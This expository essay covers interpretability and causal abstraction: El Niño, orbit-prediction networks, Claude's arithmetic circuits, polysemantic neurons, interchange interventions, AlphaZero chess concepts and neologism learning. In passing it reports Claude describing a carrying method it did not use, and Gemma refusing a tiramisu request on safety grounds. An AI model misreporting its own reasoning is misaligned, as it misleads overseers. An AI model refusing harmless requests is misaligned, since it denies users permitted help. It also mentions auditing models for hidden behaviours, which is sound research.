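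The definition refers to interventions, but nobody can intervene on the winds over the Pacific. The researchers therefore group states by the probabilities they can observe, P(y | x), and rely on a theorem to connect these groups with the causal ones. An invented example with four wind maps shows how the two groupings can differ.

| Wind map | Chance of warm sea when the map occurs naturally | Chance of warm sea if someone produced the map |
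|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% |

Observation puts maps 3 and 4 in one group and maps 1 and 2 in separate groups. The causal grouping has only two groups, because maps 1 and 2 have the same effect. They look different in the records only because something else, such as the season, influences both wind and water. By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, causal groups can merge observed groups but almost never split one, since a split would require the outside influence to cancel a real difference in effects exactly. An experimenter can therefore test one map from each observed group instead of every map, which saves far more work with thousands of maps than with four.

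### El Niño in the weather records

Winds near the equator in the Pacific normally blow from the east. They push surface water towards Asia, and cold water rises off South America to replace it. During El Niño these winds weaken, less cold water rises and the eastern Pacific warms. La Niña is the opposite state. At the time of the study, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recognised an El Niño when the temperature in a rectangle of the central Pacific averaged more than 0.5°C above normal for three months. Chalupka and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that wasn't given this definition would arrive at the same concept.

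They used records for 1979 to 2014 from the strip of ocean within ten degrees of the equator. The records combine measurements with a climate model that fills the gaps. Averaging over a moving week gave 13,140 maps of the east-west wind and as many maps of sea temperature, each with 495 grid points. The method then took four steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict each week's temperature map from the same week's wind map.
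2. Sort the wind maps into four groups according to the temperatures the network predicts for them.
3. For every temperature map, measure how close the most similar maps are within each wind group, which indicates how often such temperatures accompany that kind of wind.
4. Sort the temperature maps into four groups according to these measurements.

The first two steps compare only the average temperatures that go with two wind maps, not the full probability distributions, so two winds with the same average consequences but different extremes could look the same. Chalupka and colleagues accepted that risk because estimating those distributions for maps of this size is very difficult.

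Two of the four temperature groups turned out to be El Niño and La Niña. In one, the official rectangle was at least 0.5°C warmer than usual for the time of year in about three-quarters of the weeks. In the other, it was at least 0.5°C colder in about 85% of the weeks. The remaining two groups had warm or cold water off the American coast but almost no extreme weeks.

| Wind near the equator | Cold coast | El Niño | La Niña | Warm coast |
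|---|---|---|---|---|
| More easterly than usual | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| More westerly than usual | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly to the north | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly to the south | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

El Niño occurred only with unusually westerly winds, as climate scientists would expect.

Two comparisons suggest that the relationship between wind and temperature was the key to finding El Niño. First, the researchers grouped the temperature maps by appearance alone, using k-means, a standard method. Four groups separated El Niño and La Niña much less well than causal feature learning did, and even sixteen groups did no better than it. Second, they shuffled the weeks so that the wind and temperature data no longer matched. The program then found no real difference between its wind groups and no longer picked out El Niño. The concept seems to describe both a shape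 on a temperature map and a pattern in how wind and water behave together.

The program had no information about past El Niños, but people made several choices that helped it. They selected the equatorial Pacific, the two quantities to compare and a delay of zero between them. They also asked for four groups. With two or three, the program could not separate El Niño and La Niña from other weather. With more than four, it still found both but divided them into increasingly fine subgroups.

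### What it takes to call the wind a cause

These results come entirely from observation, and Chalupka and colleagues are careful about drawing causal conclusions from them. We can read the table as showing how wind affects the sea only if we assume that influence runs only from wind to water. But warm water also changes the air pressure, which changes the wind. The theorem about merging groups applies only to systems without such feedback, although the researchers hope that someone can extend it.

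Even without feedback, the observed groups might be finer than the causal ones, as in the invented example, and the probabilities inside them might differ from those an intervention would produce. So some experiments are necessary, but nobody can perform them on the Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues suggest using a detailed climate model instead, in which a researcher could switch the wind from one state to another and see whether El Niño becomes more likely. The answer would depend on how well the model represents the ocean.

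They do claim one causal benefit for the observational results. Causal groups can merge observed groups but not split them, so two wind maps in the same observed group must have the same effect on the sea, and no group can be ambiguous in the way that total cholesterol is. This guarantee would be valuable to anyone who planned to act on the variables, but it holds for exact groups in a system without feedback, and the Pacific study has approximate groups and feedback. A forecaster therefore has good reason to expect unambiguous groups, but still needs to check them.

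### The same concept for a different outcome

El Niño shows that a human concept can also be a good macro-variable. Fishermen, farmers and meteorologists had a name for it long before a program grouped the maps. In a domain like this, someone overseeing a climate model could use the human concept without losing much causal accuracy.

Whether a concept passes this test depends on the outcome. Dong similarly argues that whether an intervention is well defined depends on the effect of interest. In Spirtes and Scheines's invented cholesterol figures, each of the four combinations of HDL and LDL has a different chance of heart disease, so causal feature learning would keep all four apart, and total cholesterol would not be one of its variables. If a disease depended only on the sum of HDL and LDL, the method would sort the combinations into three groups with low, medium and high total cholesterol.

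More than one grouping can be correct for a single system. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt showed in another 2016 paper that data can, under specific conditions, reveal several levels of causal structure, according to Caltech's *causal & statistical inference*, a list of Eberhardt's publications. A doctor could then use coarser variables than a biochemist for the same patient without the two contradicting each other.

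The Pacific study tested El Niño only as an effect of the wind. People usually care about it as a cause, because it can bring drought, floods and poor fishing. To find out whether the concept works as a cause, a researcher would have to run the method again with sea temperatures as the detailed states and, for instance, rainfall in Peru as the outcome. The method might then find more than one El Niño group. Some climate scientists distinguish several types of El Niño that all meet the official definition. Forecasters can treat two types as one if both bring the same rain to their country, but if only one brings floods there, a forecasting model would need to separate them because they are different causes.

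## Orbits, addition and a neuron for cats and cars: the variables networks use

The pendulum and El Niño researchers designed their programs to produce a short list of variables. But developers train most neural networks only to give good answers, so researchers have to work out afterwards which internal quantities those answers depend on. These quantities may match neither human concepts nor the domain's causal variables.

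### Good orbits, bad forces

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. His rules predicted their positions very well but did not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force of attraction between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, also learns Newton's law of gravitation.

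Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each record. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data.

To find out what the network had learned, the team developed an "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when a few examples would fit many rules. The probe has four steps:

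1. Choose a candidate set of variables, known as the state. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on a few examples of each task and record its answers for other inputs.
4. Compare the answers across all the tasks. A network that relies on the state should treat two inputs alike when their states are alike, and differently when their states differ.

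The orbit network did poorly on 100 invented tasks. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

Force is a simple function of the state, so the team also tested how well the network predicted it. They trained the network on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and analyzed its predictions with symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. This produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

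| Sample | Formula that best fits the network's forces |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter under Newton's law, but doesn't change it under the formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5, which leave distance out. A comparison model given the true state recovered Newton's law for every sample.

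The formulas only summarise the network's predictions, and nobody found them inside the network. The test was also harder for the network than for the comparison model. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a list of positions reveals little about that mass, which Newton's formula includes. But the missing masses cannot explain the whole failure, because the network received the positions, which determine the distance.

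Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a set of rules of thumb, each suited to a different part of the data. An engineer who judged it by its forecasts would think it almost perfect, and would discover the problem only by testing it on something other than the next position.

### Enough of the board

The team found a clue to what such networks use instead of the state in Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. They trained five types of network on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves. The move each network rated most likely was legal about 90% of the time.

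In Othello, the state is the board position, which different sequences of moves can produce. The probe gives one score for treating identical boards alike and another for telling different boards apart, and a perfect score is 1. The transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer not trained on the games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello games lowered the second score in all five types of network.

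Training may have this effect because different boards can allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict moves doesn't need to distinguish between them. When the team trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed the same moves as the real one. All five types of network also gave more similar answers for two boards with the same legal moves than for two with different legal moves.

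The networks seem to have grouped boards by their effect on the next move, much as causal feature learning groups wind maps by their effect on the sea. The set of legal moves is a reasonable macro-variable for predicting moves but a poor one for judging who is ahead. Networks that scored better on the probe also did better when the team retrained them on new questions about the board, such as which player had more discs.

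### Two routes to 95

The inductive bias probe relies on a network's answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic instead studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the company released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates this activity with 30 million "features", units that are rarely active and often respond to something a person can describe. They traced which features influenced which others for a given question, then checked the result by changing activity inside the original model.

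One question was 36 + 59. At school, children learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude used two routes at once:

| Stage | Rough route | Last-digit route |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combine them | Their sum is near 92 | Their sum ends in 5 |

Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, and that is 95. No feature in this account represents a carried 1.

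When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method and included the words "carried the 1". Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating what people write, but learned to do arithmetic from training that rewarded right answers without prescribing a method.

Claude's explanation would suit a child learning addition, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know when Claude makes mistakes. A person who uses the school method and forgets to carry will get 85 instead of 95, and can make that mistake only in sums that involve carrying. In the simplified account of Claude's method, a bad estimate can cause an error. If the rough route gave 66 for 31 + 42, Claude would answer 63, the nearest number ending in 3, instead of 73, even though the sum has nothing to carry. A tester who believed Claude's explanation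 might never check such sums.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the last digit comes from 9 + 9. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, and not only for arithmetic exercises.

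Claude's variables are unusual, but people can understand them. "The sum of something ending in 6 and something ending in 9" is easy to grasp once someone has pointed it out. Claude's method differed from the one people expected, but the researchers could describe both in ordinary words.

That may not be typical, because the variables that nobody managed to describe could be much stranger. Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published their successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result.

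### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years this neuron was the standard example of a "polysemantic" neuron, one with several unrelated roles. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* gives the usual reading, that the neuron ended up with two features that have nothing in common.

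The leading explanation was superposition. A network has to represent more things than it has neurons, so it stores unrelated things in the same neuron if they seldom appear together. If that is right, a neuron is the wrong unit to study. Many researchers therefore tried to split a network's activity into cleaner features with sparse autoencoders, the kind of tool Parisini and colleagues used to look for missing concepts.

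Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat and car neuron famous. In October 2026 he announced that he and the rest of the field had misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons have a coherent role and that researchers can study them directly. A Chinese news article, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that on his new reading, the neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the spreading jets of a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

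The article attributes the old mistake to the method researchers used, which was to generate an artificial image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 had learned from many pictures of cats and dogs, so these images tended to fill with whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron was detecting. Cammarata's team constrained the generated images to activate the network in the way real photographs do, and looked at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it.

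Cammarata's broader evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added later improvements in network design, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller networks were coarser, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in the small networks should have combined unrelated things instead.

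Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, about 90% of neurons have one main role in each direction of activity, 7% have two related roles and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In an earlier project, which he started at OpenAI in 2023, a language model wrote explanations for the neurons of the older model GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that short explanations accounted for more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 of 307,000 cases, or 1.7%. The 90% and 1.7% figures use different standards, and Cammarata warns that his own depends on where one sets the threshold for "one thing".

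### Is it one thing or two?

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

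Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible, because someone could describe what activates every neuron in a model and still not know how millions of them together produce a lie or a line of code. Potts's complaint was fair in October, but some of the missing work has appeared since. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports that neurons in language models are sparse, meaning they are seldom active in a way that matters. It also reports that people can describe these neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

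More independent support came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to a model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in models. An overseer can therefore get some practical use out of single neurons without accepting everything in Cammarata's essay.

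"Recursive generalization", Cammarata's explanation for neurons that still look mixed, needs the most scrutiny. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" during training, and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but almost any two things can be linked by enough sensible steps, so an explanation made up afterward is weak evidence. Watching the neuron acquire each meaning in that order during training, as Cammarata says he has done, is much better evidence.

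To test the V-shape claim, a person can write down the description and then use it to predict the neuron's response to new pictures. A folded napkin should activate it, and a round-faced cat seen from the front should not. The description "cat or car" predicts the opposite in both cases. "V shape" is also a human concept, so the puzzle may have arisen because people were looking for objects while the neuron was responding to geometry.

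Researchers have to change a neuron's value to find out what the rest of the network does with it. Even a perfect description of what activates the neuron doesn't show this.

### Swapping one value for another

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network works the way a simpler model says it does. A Stanford AI Lab article explains it with a small network that adds three numbers correctly. The hidden layer has three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third number:

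S1 = first + second

answer = S1 + third

The test uses an "interchange intervention", which replaces a value from one calculation with the corresponding value from another.

1. Work through the simple model for the inputs 1, 3 and 5. S1 is 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Do the same for 4, 5 and 6. S1 is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Return to the first calculation, but replace its S1 with the 9 from the second. The simple model now gives 9 + 5 = 14.
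4. Guess where the network stores S1, for instance in L3.
5. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the value of L3.
6. Run it on 1, 3 and 5, but put the recorded value into L3. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 14.

Other hypotheses about L3 predict other outputs.

| What L3 might hold | Value taken from 4, 5, 6 | Output for 1, 3, 5 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First + second | 9 | 14 |
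| Second + third | 11 | 12 |
| First number only | 4 | 12 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | Any | 9 |

An output of 12 would rule out S1 but be consistent with two of the other hypotheses, so researchers need many swaps with different numbers. The "interchange intervention accuracy" is the percentage of swaps in which the network's output matches the simple model's. A network that answers every ordinary question correctly can still score badly if it computes its answers differently from the simple model. Claude's school-method explanation would presumably fail such a test, since nobody could find a carried 1 to swap.

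Developers can also use swaps during training. Rewarding the network for answering 14 when L3 comes from the other calculation pushes it to store S1 in L3. This lets developers choose the variables a network uses, much as a concept bottleneck does, but they have to know in advance which intermediate steps they want.

### When the map does the work

Large networks rarely represent a variable with a single neuron. Researchers therefore look for a map, a reversible formula that converts the activity of many neurons into a new set of numbers, one or more of which might represent S1. They swap those numbers, convert everything back into neural activity and let the network finish its calculation. A computer adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the simple model's as often as possible.

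*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can fail when the map may be any reversible formula, because any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the network's activity differs for every possible input, that each layer can produce every possible output and that the network has enough parts to arrange in the algorithm's order. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.

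For example, suppose the small addition network adds the second and third numbers first. Its hidden activity still differs for every input, so a flexible enough map can identify the input, add the first two numbers itself and label the result S1. When a researcher changes S1 from 4 to 9, the map can convert the new value into any pattern of activity that makes the network output 14. The network passes the test, although only the map added the first two numbers.

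Sutter and colleagues then showed that a computer can find such maps in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The simple algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names are repeated in the same order or in reverse. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched the models in 100% of swaps, even when the models had random settings and had learned nothing. It also matched two small models that never learned the task.

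However, the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. It had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than finding a variable that the model uses for names in general.

### Do restrictions solve the problem?

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers use linear ones, which can rotate or mix the neurons' values but cannot perform elaborate calculations. The theorem does not apply to linear maps. In the experiment with names, the linear map behaved as a good test should. It did badly on the untrained model, improved roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to a perfect match only once the largest model was fully trained.

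Linear maps can be too weak, however. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, which a linear map would miss. According to the paper, there was no known case of this for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, so the restriction to linear maps may do little harm there.

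Linear maps can also be too strong. Sutter and colleagues found that the map's score sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can connect features with no causal relation to each other and so imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations avoided some of these false findings but missed real variables in harder tasks.

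Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that a network stores the relevant variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that perfect agreement between a network and a simple model under matching interventions may not show where in the network each variable is. An overseer needs to know this to monitor or edit a variable. One remedy is to require that each variable have its own, non-overlapping group of neurons.

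### Human judgement in the choice of variables

A broader argument, made in 2026, is that no restriction can settle the matter, because someone has to define the variables before any causal analysis begins. Causal methods can estimate the effect of "truthfulness" on a model's answers, but they cannot determine what counts as truthfulness. A researcher who calls some internal quantity "truthfulness" has checked a few examples and found that they fit her idea of the word. Methods that find variables automatically still depend on her judgement, because she chooses the data, the algorithm and the restrictions, such as a preference for linear maps.

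The field's history gives the argument some support. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used interventions to trace facts, such as the location of a building, to particular layers of a language model. A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that this tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit for changing a fact, so the interventions had measured something other than what people thought.

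The recommended remedy is manual checking. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, the doctor John Snow went door to door to find out which company supplied each household with water. Researchers studying a language model would similarly define each variable in plain words, have another model label texts by that definition and get people to check a sample of the labels. They would publish the definitions and labelling procedure with their code, so that anyone who disagrees with a label can say why.

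The argument is right that people choose the variables, and even physics allows more than one set, but the findings are not a matter of opinion. Once someone has proposed that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, her opinion has no influence on whether the network outputs 14 or 12. Joshi and colleagues take a similar middle position, that evidence identifies a class of explanations nobody can yet tell apart, and new kinds of experiment can make the class smaller. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Some of the structure that experiments reveal may have no name yet, and people would have to learn a new concept to describe it.

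So restrictions and human judgement address different problems. Restrictions prevent a match that comes from the map rather than the network. Human judgement is needed to decide what the matched variable means, and it can fail even when the map is sound. Cammarata, for example, studies single neurons directly, so no map can create the match, but he still has wide latitude in how he describes each neuron. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatically written descriptions can score well even for random structure.

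Based on these results, an overseer could ask for three checks before relying on a claim about a network's variables. The researchers should finalize their description of the variables before they see the test cases. They should test it on new kinds of cases, like the unfamiliar names that exposed the flaw in the flexible map. They should also repeat the whole search on an untrained network, because if the method finds the same variable there, finding it in the trained network doesn't show what that network learned.

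## Chess: teaching people a machine's concepts

When a network uses a variable that has no name, people can try to learn the variable instead of approximating it with words they already have. Chess is a good test of this approach because programs have played better than any human for decades, and a player who has learned something new should find better moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They then tried to teach those concepts to four of the world's best players.

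### From a preferred move to a concept

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. The network rates the possible moves in a position and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these ratings to follow promising moves several turns ahead. The search produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that the network represents it as a direction, meaning a set of weights on its internal units. A position's score for the concept is

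score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

where the z's are the activity of the units and the v's are the weights. For each position they studied, a program searched for the simplest weights that give the preferred line a higher score than the rejected lines at every step. "Simplest" means that the weights, ignoring their signs, add up to as little as possible, which leaves most of them at zero.

Suppose three units have activities of 4, 7 and 2 in the preferred line and 4, 3 and 5 in a rejected one. A weight of 1 on the second unit and 0 on the others separates the lines, with scores of 7 and 3. A weight of −1 on the third unit and 0 on the others also separates them, with scores of −2 and −5. Because one comparison leaves several possible sets of weights, the researchers compared each preferred line with rejected lines that branched off at different points.

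To find ideas that people might not have, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero from the end of its training, one somewhat stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two chose different moves. According to Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), 1,308 games yielded 3,974 such positions.

The team also tested whether AlphaZero uses the directions this method finds. They applied the method to strategic themes that people had already labelled. When they strengthened a theme's direction inside the network, AlphaZero tended to solve more puzzles on that theme. This makes it plausible, though not certain, that AlphaZero also uses the unlabelled directions.

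### Filtering for teachable and new

Many of the directions fitted only one position or repeated something people already knew. To filter them, the team first tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it to copy the final version's moves in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

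The second filter tested each concept for novelty. The team fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in its activity for each set. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, although the positions were about equally varied. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept's weights from each set of directions. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%.

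This is a modest standard of novelty. A concept that meets it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's own network represents them, but a grandmaster may still have had the idea. Schut and colleagues concede that a new chess concept may be closely related to familiar ones, and that describing it in words will make it sound familiar.

One of the concepts involves quiet moves that provoke a weakness. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. Black's pawn is now on h6, which leaves the king exposed. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose the game without the pawn on h6.

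### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The team randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last round. The players never saw a label for any concept.

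| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | +21 |

The 2025 paper gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits both the paper's reported gain of 6 percentage points and the score of 44% in an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

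Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because results with that split and average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore much less certain than the paper suggests, though it is probably not due to chance alone.

A bigger problem is that the experiment with the players had no control group. Some of the student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but Schut acknowledges in her thesis that she did not measure the players' improvement on a concept they had not studied. A dozen puzzles with surprising solutions may have taught them to look for surprising moves. Schut replies that top players already work with chess programs all the time, and that a general improvement would be useful too. But a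 general improvement would not show that the players had learned a particular concept from the machine.

How deeply the players understood the concepts is also uncertain. On the concept with the bishop, one grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. Another concept was to put space on the board above winning back a lost pawn. A player found AlphaZero's move for it in the first round but missed part of the plan behind it, then chose a different move in the last round. The 2023 version adds that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments but decided against it. Even after the lessons, the players matched AlphaZero in fewer than half of the new puzzles.

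### A new word for a machine's concept

The grandmasters learned from examples and had no name for what they learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words for machines' concepts to understand AI. Kim also worked on the chess study.

They give several reasons for using new words. A word is quicker to use than a paragraph, and it can combine with other words. People also tend to keep only words with a useful level of detail. "Doomscroll" survives because it applies to many situations but is still specific. A new word also guards against wishful thinking. Researchers once found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became famous as the "sentiment neuron". A new label would have reminded people that the unit probably differs from what they mean by sentiment, just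 as "heart rate" in the pneumonia data differed from a patient's heart rate.

Hewitt and his co-authors also show how to add such a word to a language model. A model represents every word it reads as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method has three steps:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, for instance a copy of an unrelated word's.
2. Write prompts that contain the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each with one response that shows the concept and one that does not.
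3. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the first kind of response, and leave every other number in the model unchanged.

Anyone who doesn't use the word gets exactly the same model as before. A developer who retrains the whole model cannot promise that.

Most of their experiments teach a human concept to a machine, but one does the reverse. They had Gemma, a small model from Google, write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained a new word on the contrast between the answers Gemma scored highest and lowest. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" that word, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for the opposite kind of tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often the answers it scored lowest, so the word revealed something about the model's standards.

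### Asking a model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery and one-sentence answers, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (October 2025). They also asked Gemma what each new word meant. Many of its answers made sense, even though its training had included no descriptions of the words. It described the word for wrong answers as "a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

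A model's account of itself can be false, like Claude's claim to have carried the 1. The researchers therefore devised a test called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's description of it and checked whether the behaviour stayed the same. For the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model condense the answers into an instruction. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

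| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked well for most concepts, but a good result does not always mean that the model described itself correctly. The researchers suspect that Gemma often used "like" in its replies without mentioning the habit, and that the stronger model detected the pattern and put it into the instruction.

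A description can also work on the model but mislead a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words "machine-only synonyms". An overseer who read that a model was giving "lack answers" would probably expect the answers to be missing something, not to be brief. A stricter test would ask people to predict the model's behaviour from the description and count how often they were right.

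All seven concepts came from people, so these results provide little evidence about machine concepts. A further experiment came closer to testing one by training a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer, a property that no reader can see. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word and 28% when it contained five examples instead. People could use the word to control the property without learning what makes an answer probable.

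### Would ordinary words be enough?

In their first paper, Hewitt and colleagues defend the use of new words. They accept that people may be able to describe anything with enough existing words, but think the descriptions would be too cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one, and would struggle to form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

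Their own follow-up gives the objection some support. On average, a few sentences of plain English had nearly as much effect as the new word, and for three of the seven concepts they had more. New words may be mainly a convenience when the concept is a human one. The chess concepts are harder to put into plain English. Schut and colleagues describe one of them as, roughly, piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. A player could hardly find the right move from that phrase alone.

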